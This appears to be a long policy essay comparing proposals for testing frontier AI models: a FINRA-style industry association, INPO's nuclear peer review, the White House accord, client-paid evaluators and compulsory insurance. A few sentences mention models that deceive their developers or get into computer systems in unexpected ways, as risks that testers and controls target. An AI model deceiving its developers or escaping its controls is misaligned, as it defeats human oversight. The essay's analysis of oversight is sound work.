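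Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", passing it could become a condition of deploying a frontier model in the US. Hassabis does not say who would judge whether the procedure had proved itself, or what result would count as a pass. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system. But he wanted a precise roadmap to a mandatory one and independent audits of whether companies had met the body's standards. Without a date or criteria for making the system mandatory, a developer that preferred the voluntary one could keep arguing that the procedure needed more work.

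The last and most ambitious element of the plan is that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. Because it would have every developer's results, it could notice several of them approaching the same danger at once, which a testing lab with one or two clients could not. But a developer will slow down only if it believes its rivals will too, and Hassabis does not say how the body could punish one that carried on. Agreements between rivals to slow down also raise antitrust questions.

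The heads of other developers also want a single authority, but of a different kind. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from the day it opened, whereas Hassabis's association would have to acquire that power. OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies and use access to models and markets to secure compliance.

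### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private organisation, but Congress has made it one that brokerage firms cannot ignore. The Maloney Act, a 1938 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act, provided for associations of brokers supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. FINRA is the successor to the main association formed under the Act.

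A new firm that wants to sell shares to the public must register with the SEC. Unless it trades only on an exchange of which it is a member, it must also join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. Membership is therefore close to a licence to do business. The firm pays fees based partly on its revenue and staff size. FINRA's examiners inspect it periodically and when they suspect a particular problem, and they can demand documents and testimony. If the firm breaks the rules, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it, and can bar individual brokers from the industry. Even a large firm has to take the examiners seriously, because expulsion would remove it from the market.

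The SEC in turn controls FINRA. To change a rule, FINRA files the change with the SEC, which in most important cases publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) stresses that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as standards the industry developed. It adds that federal courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to the SEC's supervision. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities in a fast-track proceeding before the SEC could review the decision. An AI association that could block a model overnight, with no public agency to review the order, would invite the same objection.

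Without a statute, an AI association would have only the powers its members granted by contract:

| Source of power | FINRA | AI association without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law obliges most brokerage firms to join | Developers may stay out or leave |
| Fees | Every member must pay | Developers pay if they agree to |
| Examinations | Examiners can demand documents and testimony | Examiners see what the contract allows |
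| Discipline | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the market | Agreed penalties, or an expulsion that leaves the developer free to release its models |
| Rules | The SEC reviews them, and they bind all members | No public agency approves them, and they bind only those who sign |

The contract could require members to put down a large deposit, which they would forfeit if they released a model that had failed testing. Big customers could also refuse to buy from developers outside the association. But the developer that most needs testing is also the one most likely to refuse to sign.

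At least three federal agencies supervise self-regulatory organisations under statutes that provide for it. The SEC supervises FINRA, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the National Futures Association, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. Kahn therefore goes too far in writing that only the SEC has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to such organisations and oversee them. But these statutes were written for particular industries. The SEC's power over FINRA concerns firms that deal in securities, and a developer does not become one by selling access to a chatbot. A developer that listed its shares would owe investors more disclosure but would still have no duty to submit its models for testing.

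The electricity example is the most encouraging for Hassabis, because it followed the path he describes. The grid's reliability standards were voluntary for decades. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to tens of millions of people in the US and Canada, and in 2005 Congress provided for mandatory standards with penalties. So a voluntary body can turn into a compulsory one, though in this case it took the blackout to persuade Congress.

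An association may also not use the legal power it has. FINRA can label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it applied the label to no one in the first year, according to an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting that Kahn cites. SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so its clients have reason to want a tougher FINRA, and one year is a short trial. But FINRA's former enforcement chief Brad Bennett has similarly complained that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Better Markets, an advocacy group quoted by Ramzanali and Lenhart, expects an AI version of FINRA to be even weaker if it has no agency behind it.

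### The precedent of nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission blamed the plant's operators, their training and the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It told the industry to set its own safety standards and to evaluate plants against them independently. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it.

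INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other plants, who can recognize a well-run control room and know what staff in a badly run one try to hide. The team spends about two weeks watching people work, looking at equipment and going through records. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

INPO cannot fine or close a plant. Its ratings have force because it shares them with the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to sit among colleagues who know how it performed. The executives care about each other's plants because they understood after Three Mile Island that an accident at one could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed the first layer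 of insurance. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes this mutual dependence in his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

A poor INPO rating can also cost a utility money more directly, through higher insurance premiums, even if the regulator never acts on it. Plant owners insure their property through a mutual company, which they own together. The company requires INPO membership and considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums.

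The regulator, the NRC, licenses every reactor, keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to shut down. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why these powers mattered. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but peer pressure had brought little change. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO kept pressing for new management while the plant was unable to run, and the owner's top executives left the following year.

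American reactors became more reliable after 1979, with far fewer unplanned shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same period and the utilities were learning to run a fairly new technology.

Much of INPO's leverage would be missing in AI. Utilities of that period mostly had regional monopolies, so they could show a neighbour how to run a reactor without losing customers. AI developers are in what Hassabis calls an "extremely intense" commercial and geopolitical race, and might welcome a rival's bad rating. No law makes them share the cost of one another's disasters. And once a developer has published a model's weights, its US release can't be shut down as a reactor can. An AI association could adopt the ratings, the staff on loan and the private meeting fairly easily. To get similar results, it would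 also need some version of shared liability and a regulator able to force a shutdown, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

INPO also keeps its ratings confidential, which helps plant staff speak freely to its teams. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily and in confidence. A confidential rating may improve a plant, but it cannot show the public that the plant meets a standard, as a certificate is meant to. An AI association would have to decide which of its findings to publish, and developers' staff would probably tell it less if it published more.

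### From the White House to the developers' own plan

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It outlined a voluntary system, created with AI companies, for reviewing models. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal law the same week, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). It would have strengthened CAISI and written several state laws into federal law, while barring states from adopting different rules.

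The government soon went beyond voluntary review. The same month, as Ramzanali and Lenhart recount, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established procedure to follow, Axios reports. Both restrictions ended within weeks. This helps explain why so many developers welcomed Hassabis's plan to regulate them, since a fixed test with a known examiner looks attractive to a company that has suddenly had to suspend its newest models.

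Days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The sources were anonymous, and one said that Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, which was with his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The plan would have given Wall Street a role in setting safety standards alongside the AI companies, because banks were worried about cyberattacks by advanced models. It was unclear how the regulator would be funded, what it would test and what exactly the SEC would do.

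The plan then stalled, and accounts differ on why. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, cites opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both relay the same report from The Information, a technology news site, and both explanations could be true, since the executives' objections may have made officials hesitate. 李 adds that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

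OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was already working with Google and Anthropic on AI safety, and a spokesperson said the talks went back to Hassabis's July proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had written that the company would pursue voluntary standards "with or without government support" to complement mandatory federal safeguards. Altman reportedly told staff that the effort could not rely on the US government to lead it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

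On 24 September the plan got a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to create it on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, a deadline that had not passed as of 4 December.

Hassabis had asked for a federally overseen body, but this one would lack the federal oversight that gives FINRA its power. Lehane's promise that it would complement federal law is not reassuring, because in late November there was no such law. Tam, in *United States*, describes federal policy as still largely voluntary, with several bills for mandatory audits and testing pending in Congress.

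The White House had meanwhile taken up a different scheme, an accord that leading AI companies signed with Trump in September. Each company would set up internal controls and work with independent outside auditors. At a meeting in early December, the White House said that the companies had promised to hire those auditors by the end of the year, and that an independent committee to judge compliance should meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Trump calls the accord morally binding. A developer could fulfil it with an auditor of its choice, without a single testing association.

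### What the Standards Authority has yet to decide

李 describes a plan in which the Standards Authority would support third-party testing before deployment, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and set up a system for qualifying auditors. The largest open question is whether it would also test models itself, which the working group was still discussing.

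If the association does not do the testing itself, it would hardly be a single testing association. It would write the standard and decide who is fit to apply it, while several outside organisations did the testing, much as in the market of licensed labs. But an industry body would hold the job that the FRONTIER Act gives to a public official. The developers would set the standard and choose the testers, and no one outside the industry would have to approve either.

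If the association does run tests, it has to decide which ones to leave to CAISI. Some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add to them, 李 reports. Kahn notes that CAISI also lost a director in July who had been in the job for only about three months. But if the developers' own association runs a second set of tests, a government that doesn't want to pay for testing could use that as a reason to let CAISI shrink.

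Membership is also undecided. As planned, the association would cover three companies that already say they want outside testing. 李 says that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though their models could come under the standards if they became capable enough. An association without a statute cannot assess an unwilling developer, so this would also require the developer to agree or customers to insist. Stan notes that nobody has set out the association's enforcement powers.

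### The case for one body

One advantage of a single association is that it would apply the same standard in the same way to everyone. Competing labs could also share a standard, but they could not as easily share one way of applying it. Consistent application matters more than shared wording when a standard is as vague as the FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against catastrophic risk, because two honest labs could weigh the same evidence and disagree.

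A single association would also make test results easier to compare. A model's score depends heavily on test conditions, such as which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets, and how hard the tester tries to get past its safeguards. If one lab gives a model ten attempts at breaking into a system and another gives a different model a hundred, the two scores are little help in judging which model is more dangerous. An association could set the same conditions for every developer. INPO's ratings depend on this consistency, because a chief executive would not be embarrassed by a 3 if a more lenient team had rated other plants on a different scale. Quarterly revisions to the test would make scores harder to compare over time, but the association could carry some secret questions over from each version to the next.

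The shortage of experts seems to be the strongest short-run argument for a single association. Each testing lab needs people who understand pathogens, people who can break into computer systems and people who can tell when a model is concealing something, and all three are scarce. Dividing them among five labs might leave every team weak. The people the working group reportedly considered as scientific advisers show how small the field is. Beth Barnes founded and runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano already advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The argument will weaken as more people train for the work, though an association that had hired most of the experts might not welcome competitors. The argument also assumes that good testers would want to work in one large organisation, but some may have left one to become testers.

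Security is a more doubtful advantage. Thorough testing can require access to a model with its safeguards switched off, to internal documents and perhaps to its weights, and each outsider with such access gives thieves another target. A single association would mean fewer such outsiders across the industry. But if each developer hires one lab, each model has only one outside tester under either system, and a break-in at the association could expose every developer's secrets rather than those of one or two. An association would improve security mainly by spending the money for several sets of defences on one very good set, and by running the most sensitive tests inside national laboratories that already guard nuclear secrets. Hassabis's plan allows for that. An association without the government's cooperation would have to build such defences itself.

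## Who chooses and pays the tester

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer chooses and pays the lab that evaluates it, so a lab that does its job well can lose the client as a result.

Supporters of competing labs know about the problem. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play business". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing company Humane Intelligence, thinks it is "nearly impossible" at present to be a purely independent evaluator. Fathom adds that many evaluators have commercial ties to companies they might judge, and that the field has no shared definition of a conflict of interest.

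A lab can be lenient without writing anything false in its report. It may give a model too few attempts at a task, or accept the developer's explanation of a worrying result. This makes evaluator shopping hard to prove, even when everyone suspects it.

### When leniency pays

Suppose a developer lets its lab know that it will hire someone else next year unless this year's report is favourable. If the lab gives in, it keeps the profit it expects from that client. But it also risks losing its licence, and with it all its other clients. A lab that cares only about money will stay strict if:

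*chance of getting caught × value of all its future business > value of the client it would otherwise lose*

The numbers below are invented. In this example, each client is worth $2 million in future profit, a lenient lab has a 5% chance of getting caught, and a lab caught once loses all its future profit.

| Invented example | Lab with 6 clients | Lab with 600 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Value of all future business | $12 million | $1,200 million |
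| Expected loss from one lenient report | $0.6 million | $60 million |
| Gain from keeping the client | $2 million | $2 million |
| More profitable choice | Leniency | Strictness |
| Chance of detection needed to make strictness pay | Above 16.7% | Above 0.17% |

When clients are all worth the same, the necessary chance of detection is one divided by the number of clients, whatever the fee. Doubling the fee doubles both what the lab could lose and what the threatening client is worth, so a developer that pays its lab generously does not make it more likely to resist the threat.

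An outside penalty would help keep the six-client lab strict. If the lab also had to forfeit a deposit when caught, and the chance of detection were 5%, the deposit would have to exceed $28 million to be enough. That is more than twice the total profit the lab ever expects to make, and few small labs could raise it.

Frontier AI is the hard case because it has few developers. If three testing labs shared six developers equally, each would have two clients, and strictness would be profitable only if a lenient report had more than a 50% chance of being discovered. The real chance is probably far lower, because a dangerous model may never cause a disaster, and then nobody would learn that the lab had been lenient.

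A testing lab could depend less on frontier developers by also testing hospital software or bank chatbots. Big accounting and certification firms already have hundreds of clients, but they have less experience testing whether a model will deceive its developer. The specialists with that experience work for small organisations with few clients.

A large firm's size does not guarantee its independence either. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients and still approved accounts that hid the debts of one of them, the energy company Enron. Enron's fees of $52 million in 2000 were less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, but they mattered much more to the partners in its Houston office. The person who signs a report may have more to lose from angering a client than the firm does.

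Testers care about more than money. Many took up the work because they worry about AI, and some would refuse to soften a report whatever the consequences for them. But this protects the public only if the developer can't replace them with testers who worry less.

### Evidence from pollution audits

The best evidence on whether client-paid auditors are lenient with their clients comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state. The system had strong safeguards on paper. The state recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it would usually cost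 to take and analyse the required samples, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of these auditors' measurements. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

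Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do so. Some firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly on the plants covered by the new rules, where they did not depend on the plant for work. Careful licensing therefore could not have fixed the problem by weeding out a few crooked firms.

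The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, the ones the regulator was likely to punish severely, so honest reports apparently improved behaviour mainly where someone was prepared to act on them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The conflict of interest in Gujarat is the same as in AI testing, but the remedy relied on conditions that AI testing lacks. An engineer could return to the same pipe, typically within ten days, and measure the same pollutant against a fixed legal limit. There is no agreed limit for a model's tendency to deceive, and tests of models are harder to repeat. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, many more than frontier AI is likely to have.

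Copying only part of the experiment would be risky because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that they mattered, but the researchers had not randomised their timing.

### Evidence from car inspections and credit ratings

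In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price the state fixes, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages from 2007 to 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals nearby were more lenient.

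Each extra rival garage within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by somewhat less than 0.1 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, that means roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times that effect. Garages had good reason to worry about losing customers, because a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the following year.

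This evidence is observational, and areas with many garages differ from areas with few, but two details fit the explanation that garages competed on leniency. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had little effect on cars built from 2001 onwards, for which the rules left less room to manipulate the test.

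The difference between older and newer cars matters for AI because a lab has far more freedom than a mechanic to decide what to test and how hard to try. Fixing those choices in advance should make leniency harder, but it would also limit labs' freedom to improve their methods, and that freedom is supposed to justify having several labs. New garages responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established ones did, and 40% of them closed within a year. This is a concern for frontier testing because nearly every lab in a new market would also be new.

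Bennett and colleagues also show why a fixed fee may not be enough. The garages profited mainly from repairs, and passed cars to keep that business. A testing lab might similarly hope to sell a developer security advice or training data. New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its garages in 2010 and revoked 66 licences. Some garages evidently remained lenient despite this enforcement, even though each customer was worth much less to them than a frontier developer would be to its lab.

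Credit ratings are closer to frontier testing because the judgments are complicated and the clients are large. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate their risk of default. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

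Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch had grown more with those where it had grown less. As Fitch's share increased, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Companies with a poor ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a good one in industries where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was large.

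Shopping for a more lenient agency can't easily explain this. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated essentially all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid, so a company could not avoid a bad rating by refusing to buy it. Becker and Milbourn think the cause was reputation. An agency does careful, expensive work now because a good reputation will bring it profits later, and a new rival reduces those profits. In the calculation above, the value of the agency's future business fell. If they are right, licensing more testing labs could make each one less careful even if no developer shopped around.

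*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) repeated this analysis but allowed for hidden differences between industries that might have affected both the ratings and Fitch's growth. It found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. Studies of other ratings have had mixed results. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that the older agencies' ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller rival, gained share. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient to win business, though pressure from regulators reduced that temptation.

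Becker and Milbourn mention cases in which competition improved judgments, including those of stock analysts. Investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly, and short-term predictions soon turn out right or wrong. In frontier testing, by contrast, the developer pays, and feedback is even slower than for bonds, which default often enough for economists to count. The evidence from credit ratings is therefore a reason to doubt that competition alone will improve AI tests, but it doesn't provide a good estimate of how much harm competition would do.

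### Taking the choice and the money away from the developer

Random assignment addresses the conflict most directly. If an official picks the lab at random, a developer that dislikes a report cannot move next year's fee to another lab. However, a random draw may send a lab with excellent biologists to a developer whose most worrying model is good at hacking. A new lab also has to learn how the developer works and get security approval before it can do useful work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. For frontier AI, two or three years seems reasonable.

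Random assignment also removes much of the reason for having competing labs, since a lab that invents a better test gets no more work than one that doesn't. Anthropic would limit the draw to highly rated evaluators, particularly in high-stakes cases. An official could also give better labs a larger chance of being drawn. With only two qualified labs, though, the draw would leave little to chance, and both would know they will probably examine every developer eventually.

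Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund that pays the labs, so no developer could withhold a fee or offer a bonus. But if developers still choose their lab, labs may compete on leniency instead of price, as happened under New York's fixed prices. Pooled funding therefore needs labs to be assigned at random. Someone must also decide how much an adequate test costs. In Gujarat, the central fund paid nearly twice the usual price. An industry that controlled its own fund could weaken every lab by paying too little.

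Donations can replace some of the industry's money, but donors have interests too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote outside audits. Its funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Fathom campaigns for private testers, and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, could benefit if audits became common. The institute has also accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from their executives. A tester can owe a developer something even without accepting cash, and developers have given METR free model credits. None of this shows that funding has changed anyone's judgment, but it suggests that many potential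 donors have a stake in how AI is tested.

### Watching the testers

Public ratings of testing labs would make a reputation for careful work more valuable. Even well-meaning buyers now have trouble telling good testers from bad. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, tells Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning. This could reward labs for writing good reports rather than for finding problems. Developers looking for a lenient tester could also use the ratings to find one, unless the agency refused to accept reports from poorly rated labs.

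Government rechecks raise the chance of detection, but may not raise it enough. For the lab with six clients, strictness pays only if that chance is above 16.7%. If officials rechecked a fifth of its reports, as in Gujarat, and recognised leniency half the time, the chance of detection would be 10%, which is too low. If they rechecked half the reports, it would be 25%, which is enough. For labs with only two clients each, strictness would at best break even with leniency if officials missed half of all lenient reports, even if they rechecked every report.

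The small number of developers helps here, since six developers with two assessments a year would produce only twelve reports to recheck. But each recheck needs public employees who understand the tests at least as well as the lab does, and enough computing power to repeat the important ones. It also gives another group access to an unreleased model. A government able to do all this well might reasonably ask why it needs the private labs, and Anthropic accepts that public testing could eventually replace independent evaluators. The best argument for keeping the labs is that checking a sample of their work takes fewer people than doing all of it.

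A tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it, even if the testing lab's own finances are sound. A cooling-off rule could bar testers, for perhaps a year after they leave the lab, from working for any developer they have examined. The rule would also have to cover people who move from a developer to a lab, since they may be judging former colleagues or still own shares in the developer.

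A cooling-off period costs the government little but makes it harder for testing labs to hire. The people they most need can earn more at developers, and some will refuse a testing job that restricts where they can work next. A long cooling-off period might protect a lab's independence but leave it with nobody capable of testing a frontier model. Such rules also can't do much on their own. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant was also meant to stop auditors from getting too close to their clients, and nearly a third of audits were still false.

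### Making an insurer bear the risk

All of these remedies are meant to make a tester act as if a wrong answer would harm it. Compulsory insurance would make that harm real, because an insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own capital. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, a US research organisation, proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead of letting them choose their own certifier.

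Suppose an insurer sells a developer a policy that pays up to $1 billion after a disaster. If the insurer believes the chance of a full claim is 1% a year, it must charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If poor safeguards make the true chance 3%, the break-even price is $30 million, and an insurer that charges $10 million will lose an average of $20 million a year. Leniency therefore costs the insurer money even if no official notices. The developer can save $20 million a year by improving its safeguards enough to lower the chance from 3% to 1%, provided the insurer can tell that it has.

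Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, describes another advantage in a January 2026 post for the Institute for Law & AI. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gains nothing from their added safety. An insurer covering most of the street would gain from it, so it has more reason than any one owner to pay for fireproofing. Similarly, an insurer covering several developers could gain from research into safeguards that all of them could use. Trout's employer would also gain from a law that obliged developers to buy insurance.

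The usual reply is that nobody knows how to price catastrophic AI losses. Fire insurers have long records of fires, but no comparable record exists for engineered pandemics caused by AI models. At the 3% annual risk in the example above, there is about a 74% chance that ten years will pass without a claim. An insurer could charge far too little throughout that time and look more successful than its cautious rivals. Competition among insurers could then produce much the same leniency as competition among testing labs, except that a disaster would eventually bankrupt the lenient insurers.

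CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a more basic problem for insurers of businesses that use AI. They can't see which models a customer runs, how it governs them, or whether its claimed safety controls exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers said about their security. Compulsory insurance for developers would therefore need skilled outside testers too. But the insurer could choose and pay them, and it would want accurate results more than the developer does because its own money is at risk.

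In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor who favours making developers pay for the risks they create, concedes that no plausible insurance could cover an accident that killed a million people. Even at $1 million per death, the damages would come to $1 trillion. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. The government could promise to cover losses above the limit, but taxpayers would then bear the most important part of the risk.

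Investors might supply some of the missing capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but lose them their money if a specified disaster occurs. Developers with poor safety practices would pay a higher rate, set by an independent safety index. The essay compares this index to a credit rating, which is a concern given Fitch's history, and someone would still have to choose and pay the people who compile it.

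Insurance also probably won't work unless developers are legally liable for harm, as Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state policy paper. A company has little reason to insure against lawsuits it cannot lose. Lawmakers would have to choose between insurance and the broad immunity that early versions of SB 813 offered certified developers, because immunity would leave the insurer with almost nothing at risk.

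Compulsory insurance looks most useful for serious but limited disasters, such as a cyberattack that costs a few hundred million dollars, because an insurer can pay the full loss and might see enough smaller incidents to learn from. It is a poor substitute for testing when the risk is a pandemic.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September and are about to hire their own auditors without any of these protections. CNA (2026) reports the dates they agreed with administration officials on 3 December.

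The auditors are due by 31 December 2026. By the same day, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and announce how it will introduce internal controls, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company will also draw an independent committee from its own board to review compliance, and the target date for the committee to meet is also 31 January.

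The order of these dates is odd, because an auditor could start work a month before the company finishes writing its own standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to examine. The board committee could meet to review compliance with those standards on the day they take effect. Directors who don't work for the company may well ask harder questions than its executives would, but they still owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, not to people outside it.

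Auditors seem to have less to lose by being lenient here than under the FRONTIER Act. No public body licenses them, so a lenient auditor risks only its reputation, and little of that if nobody outside the company reads its findings. A large accounting firm would have business with other clients to protect, whereas a specialist AI tester would be better able to judge the models but might depend heavily on this one contract. An auditor could also work for several of the six companies at once. It would then have less to fear from losing one of them, but the industry would be relying on a single opinion.

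The accord is still better than having no outside auditors. Some companies may choose demanding auditors because they want to know about dangers in their own models, or because they expect regulation and want to influence it. Companies could also make the arrangement more credible without waiting for Congress. Each could publish its auditor's name and fee, what else the auditor sells it, and how much access the auditor had. It could also sign a three-year contract that it cannot cancel after a critical report.

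## Who controls a single association

If a single association is lenient, no rival will reach a stricter verdict and embarrass it, so somebody else has to notice.

In finance, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, owned the Nasdaq stock market in the early 1990s and policed the dealers who traded on it. The dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks the dealers almost never quoted odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured NASD for failing to police the dealers. NASD had to spend $100 million over five years on better oversight and give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry.

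Christie and Schultz could expose the problem because the price quotes were public. Outsiders can't look up how an unreleased AI model behaves, so an AI association could stay lenient much longer unless it published its test records or let outsiders repeat some of its tests.

### How members gain control

The obvious way for the industry to control a single association is through board seats. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). If the industry governors vote together, they need only two more votes for a majority. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. But in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report a worry about "composition drift", in which public governors' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board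 away from the public's priorities.

Thomas supports a FINRA-style body for AI. Under his proposal, developers would jointly elect the industry governors, so that no single company could easily push through rules that suit it. Independent governors would outnumber the industry governors by two or three, but each new independent would need majority support from both groups. Thomas wants this rule to select people the industry respects, but it would also let developers block anyone they expected to be tough on them. Over several years, that power could matter more than the number of seats each group holds.

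Members can also use the budget to influence the association. If three developers shared the cost equally, each could threaten to withdraw a third of the association's money, whereas FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can afford to lose any one of them. Thomas proposes collecting the money from companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This would offer only limited protection, because Google both develops AI and sells computing power, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. His proposed legal minimum for the charge is more useful, because it would stop the industry from underfunding the association.

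An association's staff may go easy on a company they hope to join, just as a private lab's testers may. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. He would use permanent staff for most of the work but borrow developers' employees for the committees that draft rules. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) argues that few developers are likely to lend their key people, because they could lose both the people and company secrets. Its author, who sits on INPO's advisory board, thinks enough engineers care about the problem to staff a peer review system without borrowing employees, if it pays well.

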